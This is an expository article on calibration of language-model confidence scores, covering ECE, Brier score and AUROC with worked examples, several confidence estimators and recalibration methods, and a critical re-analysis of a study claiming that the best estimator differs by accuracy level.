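# Calibration of language-model confidence at low, medium and high accuracy

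## What calibration measures and how confidence is obtained

Language models answer some questions incorrectly, and their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones. A confidence score helps the person or program receiving an answer decide whether to act on it, check it or discard it. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that a particular answer is correct. Any procedure that produces such scores is a confidence estimator.

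Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of correct answers. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and likewise for every other value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for all p from 0 to 1. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace the concept to weather forecasting and reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so the forecaster had put the chance of rain slightly too low in that range. A single answer from a language model, like a single day's forecast, cannot show whether a confidence of 80% was right, so every measure of calibration needs a set of labelled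 answers, meaning answers already marked correct or incorrect.

A model's accuracy level in a given setting is the share of its answers that are correct. Different confidence estimators have the smallest calibration error at different accuracy levels, and the calibration measures themselves change with accuracy even when the confidence scores stay the same.

### Four measures and ten answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure. An analyst sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence (ten bins of equal width are a common choice), takes the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its size:

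ECE = Σ (n(k) / N) × |acc(k) − conf(k)|

Here n(k) is the number of answers in bin k and N is the number of answers overall. Zero is the best possible value.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower is better. Squaring makes confident errors expensive: a confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 on a correct answer and 0.81 on a wrong one.

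Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfidence is the amount by which it falls short. Expected calibration error (ECE) discards the sign of this difference, so *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably language models report confidence, gives the signed difference alongside calibration error.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of the actual confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

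Suppose a model answers ten questions and its confidence takes three values:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. For the Brier score, the four answers at 0.9 contribute 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84, the four at 0.7 contribute 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.16, and the two at 0.4 contribute 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The total is 2.52, and dividing by ten answers gives 0.252. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

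Mean confidence is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.60, an overconfidence of 0.12. This is less than the ECE because the model was underconfident on the two answers at 0.4, which offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere in a signed average. Errors also offset each other within a bin, so putting all ten answers in one bin would lower the ECE from 0.16 to 0.12 without any change in the model.

The choice of bins matters, but how much depends on the data. With only 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, got drastically different pictures of calibration from 9, 10 and 11 bins. With larger samples from language models the effect can be small, so binning is mostly a concern when two methods have similar calibration errors. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared two sources of confidence on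 734 to 1,155 questions at a time. Switching between ways of estimating ECE changed the difference between the sources by only 0.005 to 0.027, while the difference itself was typically about 0.3.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. For classification, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probability of the predicted label's token.

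The probability of an answer is how likely the model is to write those words, which may differ from how likely they are to be true. It depends heavily on the preceding text, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and measured its score after two prompts: the bare question, and the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Across five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, the mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked as well as the level of their scores.

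Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the model the question and its own full answer, ask for a number from 0 to 100, and divide it by 100. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities up to 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9. If the model hedges without being asked, the hedge has to be converted into a number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of converting "I am not very sure" to 0.3, by a manual rule or with the help of another model.

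*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports that stated confidence became the predominant method for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, because it requires only text. The method can also fail because the response contains no readable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave a usable confidence on fewer than 5% of items in three of five datasets when the prompt was worded slightly differently. A calibration figure computed from those responses would cover only a small fraction of each of the three datasets.

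P(True) combines self-assessment with token probabilities. The model first answers a question, then is shown its answer and asked whether it is true or false. The score is the probability it assigns to the token for "true". The name comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Two months earlier, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) had defined nearly the same quantity as an "indirect logit". P(True) avoids a weakness of answer probability. If a model could write "Paris", "Paris, France" or "the city of Paris", its probability is split among the three wordings, so each looks less certain than the model is about the fact. A true-or-false judgement assesses the answer's content regardless of wording. The method requires a second query and still needs access to token probabilities.

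Sampling agreement means asking a model the same question several times and using the share of answers that agree as the confidence. The answers can differ because models usually pick tokens with some randomness. Yang and colleagues collect ten answers and count how many match the first. The first answer counts as matching itself, so the score ranges from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* instead uses the frequency of the most common answer, which gives a different score when the first answer is in the minority. If the answers split six to four and the first is among the four, this method gives 0.6, while matching against the first gives 0.4. Both methods take several times as much computation as a single answer and need a rule for when two answers count as the same. Both also give a confidence of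 1 to a model that makes the same mistake all ten times.

An auxiliary model is a separate model, usually small, trained on labelled answers to predict whether an answer is correct. Its input can be the text of the question and answer, the main model's internal activity, or any of the scores above. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* describes a forerunner called P(IK), the probability that "I know". Anthropic researchers trained models to predict, before seeing any particular answer, whether they would get a question right. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of task and carried over partly to new ones, where they were less well calibrated. These results are for models from 2022, but every auxiliary model depends on labelled examples.

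### Adjusting scores afterwards

An analyst can also take an existing score and correct it with a function fitted on labelled answers, which is called recalibration. Platt scaling, developed in the 1990s for another kind of classifier, computes

c′ = σ(wz + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here z is the raw score on an unbounded scale, and w and b are fitted numbers. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that this formula is poorly suited to a score c that already lies between 0 and 1, and that such a score should first be transformed, for example with the logit, z = ln(c / (1 − c)).

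Temperature scaling has a single fitted number, T. For a model choosing among several options with raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the new probability of option i is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. Neither changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) observes that, for a single score with two outcomes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0 (and w = 1/T). Both methods are fitted by minimising log-loss, the average of −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, on labelled examples kept apart from training. When Guo and colleagues tried temperature scaling in 2017, mostly on image classifiers, one network's ECE on a standard image set fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. They assumed that the examples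 for fitting and testing came from the same distribution, which is not always true in deployment.

For a single confidence score, Platt scaling can correct overconfidence that temperature scaling cannot. A confidence of 0.9 has a logit of ln 9, or about 2.2. With T = 2, the logit halves and the confidence becomes 0.75. Larger temperatures bring it closer to 0.5 but never below, because dividing a positive logit by T leaves it positive. If answers given at 0.9 are correct only 40% of the time, temperature scaling therefore cannot lower the score enough. Platt scaling can, because b shifts every logit. With w = 1 and b = −2.6, 0.9 becomes 0.4. (With four answer options, temperature scaling can lower the confidence further, because the limit is then 0.25.) Neither method changes the order of single scores as long as w is positive, so AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers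 from wrong ones, stays the same.

### The same confidence for every answer

How far do ECE and the Brier score depend on accuracy alone? Yang and colleagues answer with a deliberately crude case, in which every answer gets the same confidence q and a share a of the answers is correct. All the answers land in one bin, whose mean confidence is q and whose accuracy is a, so

ECE = |a − q|

For the Brier score, each correct answer costs (1 − q)² and each wrong one costs q². Weighting by their shares gives

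Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

With q = 0.9, at a low, a medium and a high accuracy level, the results are:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 65% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The model reports 90% confidence on every question in all three rows, but its ECE is terrible on hard questions, mediocre on medium ones and perfect on easy ones. Only AUROC stays the same, at chance level, because every pair of answers is tied in confidence. ECE and the Brier score move in opposite directions once accuracy exceeds the stated confidence, q. At 97% accuracy, the model is underconfident and its ECE rises again to 0.07, while its Brier score continues to fall, to 0.034. For a model that always reports 100% confidence (q = 1), both formulas reduce to the error rate, 1 − a.

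Language models often repeat a few numbers when asked for their confidence. Dai and Wang asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. A shorter scale does not prevent this clustering. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, mostly answered 8 or 9 when asked for a confidence from 0 to 9. In Dai and Wang's experiment, AUROC still ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so the occasional departures from a model's most common number helped to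 identify which answers were wrong.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes several things together, and it is possible to take them apart. Dimitriadis and colleagues write it as

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the amount by which the score would improve if one replaced the confidence values with the best recalibrated values that keep their order. Discrimination is the amount by which those recalibrated values beat a constant forecast of the overall accuracy a. Uncertainty is the Brier score of that constant forecast, which works out at a(1 − a). When confidence takes only a few values, and accuracy never falls as confidence rises, the terms agree with a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

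miscalibration = Σ (n(k) / N) × (acc(k) − c(k))²

discrimination = Σ (n(k) / N) × (acc(k) − a)²

Here c(k) is the k-th confidence value and acc(k) is the accuracy of the answers that received it. For the ten answers in the first table, miscalibration is 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.027. Discrimination is 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.015, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 0.027 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.252, the same Brier score as before.

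Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. It peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are correct and falls to 0.09 when 90% are. In the constant-confidence case, discrimination is zero and miscalibration is (q − a)², so the Brier score of 0.49 at 40% accuracy is the sum of 0.25 for miscalibration and 0.24 for uncertainty. At 90% accuracy, miscalibration is also zero, which leaves a Brier score of 0.09 from uncertainty. The two scores differ by 0.40, and 0.15 of that difference would remain even if the model had been perfectly calibrated both times.

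The constant forecast of a assigns every answer the same confidence, the base rate, which is the overall accuracy in a setting. Building it requires only a sample of labelled answers. Its one bin has mean confidence a and accuracy a, so its ECE is exactly zero. Its discrimination is also zero, because a constant confidence can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Silva Filho and colleagues warn of this loophole and advise reporting ECE together with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster gives the true probability. If an answer is correct with probability p and gets confidence c, the expected Brier penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at c = p. The advice is sound, but the Brier score alone does not always close the loophole. In the example of ten answers, giving every answer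 a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.24, better than the model's 0.252, although the model's confidence contains some information about which answers are correct and a constant 0.6 contains none. The model scores worse because its miscalibration adds 0.027 to the penalty, while its discrimination subtracts only 0.015. If its confidence levels were recalibrated to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, its Brier score would fall to 0.225, better than the constant's 0.24.

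Good forecasters can also score worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. In the Niamey data of Dimitriadis and colleagues, the ensemble forecast of the European weather centre, which they describe as world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266. Forecasting the season's actual frequency of rain every day would have scored 0.244. The ensemble's ability to discriminate between wet and dry days lowered its score by 0.044, but its miscalibration raised it by 0.066.

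An expected calibration error of zero can be of little use to someone deciding which answers to trust. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and a reviewer has time to recheck 100. If the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but the reviewer can only pick at random and will find 10 of the 100 errors on average. If every wrong answer had a lower confidence score than every right one, the reviewer could recheck the 100 lowest-scoring answers and find all the errors, even if the scores were badly calibrated.

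## The case for a different method at each accuracy level

A confidence estimator that suits a weak model may suit a strong one badly. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, compared estimators in 192 settings and found a different winner by expected calibration error (ECE) at each accuracy level:

| Accuracy | Estimator with the lowest ECE |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | Calib-1, a small classifier trained on one model's answers, with focal loss |
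| 50 to 70% | Calib-n, a classifier trained on several models' answers, followed by Platt scaling |
| Above 70% | Answer probability, followed by Platt scaling |

Stated confidence ranked last at every accuracy level. If the pattern holds generally, a developer should measure a model's accuracy before choosing a confidence estimator. The study's tables support part of this advice, but they also suggest that the two methods that ranked first above 50% accuracy did so because of faulty Platt scaling.

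### Twelve models, four prompts, four question sets

The experiment covered 12 open models from the Llama, Phi, Gemma, Qwen and Mixtral families. Seven have 2 to 9 billion parameters and five have 27 to 72 billion. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current models, so their accuracies don't represent what current models can do.

The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science), and WikiQA and Natural Questions (NQ), which both collect questions that people typed into search engines. Xia and colleagues used 2,000 questions from each set for training and 1,000 for testing, except for WikiQA, where they used 1,040 and 293. Every model answered under four prompts: a request for a short best guess, a request for a best guess plus the probability that it was correct, an instruction to think step by step, and a few-shot prompt with six solved examples before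 the question.

Another language model, Prometheus 2, marked each answer 1 if it meant the same as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Its marking mistakes probably favour trained estimators a little, because those estimators are both trained and evaluated on its marks.

The comparison covers 192 settings, one for each combination of twelve models, four prompts and four question sets. Each setting has one accuracy, and each estimator has its own ECE there. Stated confidence is available in only 48 settings because only one prompt asked for it. The other existing methods were answer probability, with and without Platt scaling, and APRICOT, an auxiliary model that Ulmer and colleagues introduced in 2024. APRICOT groups similar questions, measures the language model's accuracy in each group, and trains a classifier to predict that accuracy from the text.

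### How Calib-1 and Calib-n work

Calib-1 is an auxiliary model for a single language model. It builds on BERT, a text-reading network that Google released in 2018, in a version with 110 million parameters. Training takes four steps:

1. The language model answers the training questions, and the marker gives each answer a 1 or a 0.
2. BERT reads the question and the answer as one string, with a separator between them, and condenses it into 768 numbers.
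3. A final layer turns these numbers into one raw score, and the sigmoid function σ turns the score into a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network, over five passes through the data, to bring the confidence closer to the mark.

Calib-1 has no access to the language model's token probabilities. It can learn which kinds of questions the model tends to get wrong and which answers look out of place, but BERT is too small to check many facts.

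Calib-n estimates confidence from several models' answers to the same question. BERT processes each question-and-answer string separately, then the final layer combines the results into one confidence per model. If six models answer "Paris" and a seventh answers "Lyon", the classifier can learn to give the seventh a lower confidence. Xia and colleagues trained one such classifier for the seven small models and another for the five large ones. Sharing a classifier reduces training, but getting a confidence for one model's answer requires running the other models too.

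The usual training loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy, another name for log-loss. Write p for the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome, which is c for a correct answer and 1 − c for a wrong one. Then

cross-entropy = −ln p

focal loss = α × (1 − p)^γ × (−ln p)

Focal loss comes from computer vision, where easy examples can outweigh hard ones in training. Xia and colleagues kept its usual settings, α = 0.25 and γ = 2. Their printed formula has an extra minus sign, presumably a typo, that would reverse the aim of training. The factor (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, shrinks the loss on examples it already gets right. Cross-entropy is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 2.30 at p = 0.1, which is 22 times as much. The corresponding focal losses are 0.00026 and 0.466, so the bad prediction counts about 1,770 times as much as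 the good one.

According to the paper, focal loss helps because it concentrates training on answers where confidence and correctness are far apart. It also pulls scores towards 0.5, which may matter more. Unlike cross-entropy and the Brier score, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer is correct with probability 0.8, the confidence with the lowest expected focal loss is about 0.63. This pull can offset the extreme scores that a classifier tends to produce after repeated passes over only 2,000 examples.

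A variant wins when it has the best result in a given setting on one of four measures: ECE, ECE after temperature scaling, Brier score or AUROC. Among classifiers for the small models, Calib-1 won 316 times with focal loss and 112 times with cross-entropy. For the large models, the counts were 193 and 101. Calib-n gained nothing from focal loss on the large models, winning 155 times with it and 159 times with cross-entropy. A third loss, which trains the classifier only to rank correct answers above wrong ones, won fewer than 40 times in every group.

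### Which errors fall as accuracy rises

Xia and colleagues sorted the settings by accuracy and plotted each estimator's ECE against it. ECE falls as accuracy rises for four estimators: answer probability, answer probability with Platt scaling, stated confidence, and Calib-n (trained with cross-entropy) with Platt scaling. It stays fairly flat for APRICOT, Calib-1 and unscaled Calib-n. This is the study's main argument for auxiliary models, whose calibration depends much less on how hard the questions are.

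The paper's tables show the same pattern. These are averages of the reported ECE for the five large models on NQ, the hardest question set, and on TriviaQA, an easier one:

| Estimator | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (one prompt only) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Answer probability | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Answer probability, Platt scaling | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| APRICOT | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Calib-1, focal loss | 0.07 | 0.09 |
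| Calib-n, cross-entropy | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Calib-n, cross-entropy, Platt scaling | 0.15 | 0.04 |

(The paper defines ECE with squared gaps, but the values must be ordinary absolute gaps. An average squared gap cannot exceed the Brier score, and several of the reported values do.)

The trained classifiers' error varies less with accuracy than that of the untrained scores, but all three classifiers have a larger error on the easier set. The best method at low accuracy also leads only narrowly. On NQ, Calib-1 with focal loss has an average error of 0.066, compared with 0.067 for Calib-n with cross-entropy.

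The last-place ranking of stated confidence also needs qualifying, because its curve covers a single prompt, while the others also include the few-shot prompt, under which answer probability had much lower errors. With the prompt held fixed, average ECE on NQ is 0.45 for stated confidence and 0.43 for unscaled answer probability, and stated confidence has the lower ECE for three of the five models. Xia and colleagues did not try Platt scaling on stated confidence, but they did report ECE after fitting a single scaling parameter to each estimator's scores. On this measure stated confidence does better, averaging 0.13 on NQ and 0.09 on TriviaQA, against 0.27 and 0.25 for answer probability under the same prompt. Much of the error in stated confidence was in the overall level of the numbers, which a developer with some labelled answers can correct.

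Xia and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in January 2025 and published the final one in July, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Both versions report the same ranking by accuracy and the same results for the large models on NQ. The first version defined its measure of discrimination as the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers covered. The published version defines it as AUROC but prints the same values, so this looks like a correction to the text and not a new result. The published version also describes the final layer as taking in 768 numbers for each model, which Calib-n needs to compare answers, instead of 768 in total, which is enough for only one answer. It also adds a test on question sets that the classifiers had not trained on.

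### Why high scores suit high accuracy

Xia and colleagues attribute the falling curves to where the scores cluster. In earlier work on hate-speech detection, Min Zhang and colleagues had found that answer probability and stated confidence concentrate in a fixed range, usually a high one, regardless of task difficulty. Such scores behave much like a constant confidence of 0.9, whose ECE falls as accuracy approaches 90% even though the estimator has not improved.

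A different group, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), had reported the same effect for stated confidence in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, three sizes of Llama 2 and the Chinese model Baichuan 2 on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The models favoured a few expressions, such as "Highly Likely", 0.8 and 0.9, and the authors used this to explain why the ECE of stated confidence improves when accuracy is between 70 and 90%. Their tables give 24 pairs of accuracy and ECE for confidence stated as a number:

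| Accuracy | Settings | Lowest ECE | Mean ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 8 | 0.199 | 0.341 | 0.499 |
| 50 to 70% | 8 | 0.107 | 0.180 | 0.236 |
| 70 to 90% | 7 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.087 |
| Above 90% | 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Every setting above 70% accuracy had a lower ECE than any setting below it. The more accurate of these 2023 models are also larger and better trained, so some of the improvement may come from better self-assessment. But confidence scores clustered in a narrow range would produce much the same table even without better self-assessment. To measure clustering, Zhang and colleagues computed how evenly an estimator's scores spread over ten bins, on a scale from 0 (all in one bin) to 1 (equal shares). Stated confidence from the largest Llama 2 model scored between 0.29 and 0.52.

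Their own estimator spreads its scores more widely, between 0.80 and 0.92 for the same model. It combines two quantities. The first is uncertainty about the question: the model answers ten times, and the estimator computes the entropy of the answers, scaled so that 0 means full agreement and 1 an even split over all the options. The second is fidelity, or how firmly the model holds to an answer. Suppose it chose option A. The procedure replaces the text of A with "All other options are wrong" and asks again. A model that still picks A has a fidelity of 1. If it moves to C, the procedure removes A, puts the same sentence in place of C's text and repeats the question. A model that now stays with C has produced the chain A, C. Each step back along the chain doubles the weight, so A gets 4/6, or 0.67, and C gets 0.33. The final confidence is

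confidence = (1 − uncertainty) × fidelity

with fidelity averaged over the chains when the ten answers differ.

Results from Zhang and colleagues give some independent support for matching the method to the accuracy level. In all 15 settings where accuracy was 70% or lower, this estimator had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared. Above 70%, it had the lowest ECE in only three of nine settings, and stated confidence, given as a number or a phrase, had the lowest in the other six. One likely reason is that the estimator multiplies two numbers that never exceed 1, which tends to produce low scores that suit hard questions but are too low for easy ones.

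The two studies therefore disagree about stated confidence at high accuracy. It performs best in most settings above 70% accuracy in one study but ranks last in the other. The level of the stated confidences probably explains much of the disagreement. In the study by Xia and colleagues, 82% of the confidences that Llama 3.1 70B stated on TriviaQA fell into a single bin, and the ECE was 0.31, so most were far above the model's accuracy. Few settings in that study reached the accuracy of 80% or more at which GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence did well.

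### Faulty Platt scaling

Clustering explains why the error of unscaled scores falls. It should not explain the success of the two methods that do best above 50% accuracy, because both use Platt scaling, which is meant to move scores to the right level. Xia and colleagues fitted the scaling on separate validation answers. A good fit would bring average confidence close to accuracy in every setting, hard or easy, and the scaled curves would be flat.

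On NQ, Platt scaling made Calib-n's calibration worse in all 20 combinations of large model and prompt, raising its average ECE from 0.067 to 0.150. With Gemma 2 27B and the prompt that asks for a probability, for example, ECE rose from 0.069 to 0.202. On TriviaQA, scaling lowered Calib-n's ECE in 19 of the 20 combinations, from an average of 0.126 to 0.037.

The formula in the paper is

c′ = σ(ac + b)

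where c is the original confidence and a and b are fitted numbers. It works on the confidence itself instead of its logit, which Silva Filho and colleagues advise against, but this alone cannot explain the damage. With a = 0 and b = −0.8, for example, every answer gets a confidence of 0.31. A free intercept b thus lets the scaling fall back on the base rate, whatever the original scores look like. The authors chose a and b to minimise the mean squared error, which is the Brier score, so on the validation answers the result should be at least as good as that fallback. On the test answers in the Gemma setting, the Brier score after scaling was 0.255. A constant confidence of 0.5, which takes no fitting at all, always scores exactly 0.25.

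In the reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence bin by bin, unscaled Calib-n put no more than 22% of Llama 3.1 70B's NQ answers in any one bin. After scaling, one bin held 79%. Scaled answer probability put 91% of the answers in a single bin on NQ and 96% on TriviaQA. On the other two question sets, two bins held at least 94% of the scaled scores from either estimator.

We can use the tables to estimate where these narrow bands lie. When all scores are nearly equal, the Brier score is close to a(1 − a) + ECE², where a now stands for accuracy. In the Gemma setting, a(1 − a) is therefore about 0.255 − 0.202² = 0.214, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 31%. The scaled scores then average about 0.31 + 0.20 = 0.51. The same calculation for the other four large models, with the same prompt, gives averages between 0.51 and 0.53. The scores seem to have stopped just above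 0.5, although accuracy on these questions was well below 50%.

The formula produces this result if b stays at zero. If a is positive, no scaled score can then fall below 0.5, and if a = 1, every score lies between 0.50 and 0.73. An intercept missing from the code or a fit that stopped too early could leave b at zero. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and Xia and colleagues do not discuss it. They do observe that Platt scaling "produces a narrow range of confidence scores" and conclude that it does not help Calib-n in general.

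If the inference is right, much of the ranking above 50% accuracy depends on how close each method's scores are to the accuracy. Scaled Calib-n has scores from just above 0.5 upwards, so its ECE is small when accuracy is between 50 and 70%. Answer probability is higher both before and after scaling, with estimated averages between 0.59 and 0.69 on NQ under the same prompt, so it suits somewhat higher accuracies. Scaling harmed Calib-n in only one TriviaQA combination, Llama 3.1 70B with the few-shot prompt, where ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.115. This fits the account, because by the same kind of estimate that combination had the highest accuracy of the 20, at about 77%.

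ECE also favours narrow bands for a purely statistical reason. Even a perfectly calibrated estimator has some ECE on a finite test set, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With 1,000 answers and an accuracy near 60%, the expected ECE is about 0.04 for ten equally full bins and about 0.02 for two. The better estimators often differ in ECE by only about this much.

### What else changes with accuracy

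In Xia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy changed only when the question set, the prompt or the model changed, and each of these can also affect calibration in other ways. The few-shot prompt is the clearest example. It generally raised accuracy and had the best calibration in 546 comparisons, more than twice as many as the runner-up (227), but it also changed the confidence scores themselves. For Gemma 2 27B on NQ, replacing the prompt that asks for a probability with the few-shot prompt cut the ECE of answer probability from 0.445 to 0.235, while AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.584. Answer probability moved closer to the model's accuracy on average but became much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, and a plot of ECE against accuracy shows only the improvement. Separating these influences would require an evaluation that holds accuracy fixed.

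The boundaries at 50 and 70% are also less certain than they look. They were read off a plot in which the curves cross, and the paper gives no average per range and no margin of error. It also reports that no single method is consistently best across models, question sets and prompts.

Results from individual settings with accuracy above 70% support this. On TriviaQA with the few-shot prompt, Gemma 2 27B had an estimated accuracy of 72%, and scaled answer probability had an ECE of 0.013, against 0.095 for Calib-1 with focal loss. On SciQ, where the same model and prompt reached about 79%, Calib-1 had the lower ECE, at 0.038 against 0.080. Calib-1 also had the lower ECE for Llama 3.1 70B on TriviaQA with the few-shot prompt, at 0.042 against 0.105. For Gemma 2 9B on SciQ, at about 76% accuracy, scaled answer probability was better, at 0.053 against 0.068. These results give a developer whose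 model is right 80% of the time no clear reason to prefer answer probability.

The range "above 70%" also covers only accuracies up to around 80%, the highest in the study's 192 settings. Zhang and colleagues have only one model and question set with accuracy above 90%, GPT-4 Turbo on a set of school science questions, where it scored 92.8%. Sampling agreement had an ECE of 0.067 there, stated confidence had 0.080, and their own estimator had 0.127, although it did best in every setting up to 70%.

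## The case for estimators trained on labelled answers

Untrained confidence scores tend to stay at one level however often the model is right, so each is well calibrated only around a particular accuracy. An estimator trained on thousands of labelled answers can learn how often the model is right and set its confidence level to match. It can also learn which questions and answers tend to go wrong. Its calibration error then need not grow when the model is often wrong, and a developer could use one method at every accuracy level.

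Logistic regression, the simplest trained estimator, shows why. It computes

c = σ(w·x + b)

where x is a list of numbers describing the question, the answer or the model's internal state. Training chooses the weights w and the intercept b that minimise log-loss. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to b is zero, which means

Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

On the training answers, the confidences add up to the number of correct answers, so mean confidence equals accuracy whether the model was right 20% or 90% of the time. The two should also be close on new answers from the same source. Confidence can still be too high for some groups of answers and too low for others, because these errors can cancel out in the mean.

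In a follow-up to the comparison of 192 settings, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten estimators on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They used 2,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions from each of four sets. Accuracy fell by nearly 50 percentage points from SciQ, the easiest set, to PopQA, the hardest. These are the average ECEs of six of the estimators:

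| Estimator | SciQ | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Answer probability | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Calib-1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| P(IK), a linear probe | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| SAPLMA, a neural probe | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Attention score | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

As the argument implies, the error of stated confidence quadruples from the easiest set to the hardest, while the error of Calib-1, the small text classifier, never exceeds 0.10.

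The last row shows that an estimator can achieve such a result while barely separating right from wrong answers. The attention score reduces the attention pattern in one of the model's layers to a single number, which a logistic regression trained on labelled answers converts into a confidence. Its AUROC is only 0.55 to 0.61, so the confidence is little more than the base rate. Calib-1 is more informative, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.78. Training corrected the level of the scores, but plain answer probability still separates right from wrong answers better than Calib-1 on all four sets, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.84.

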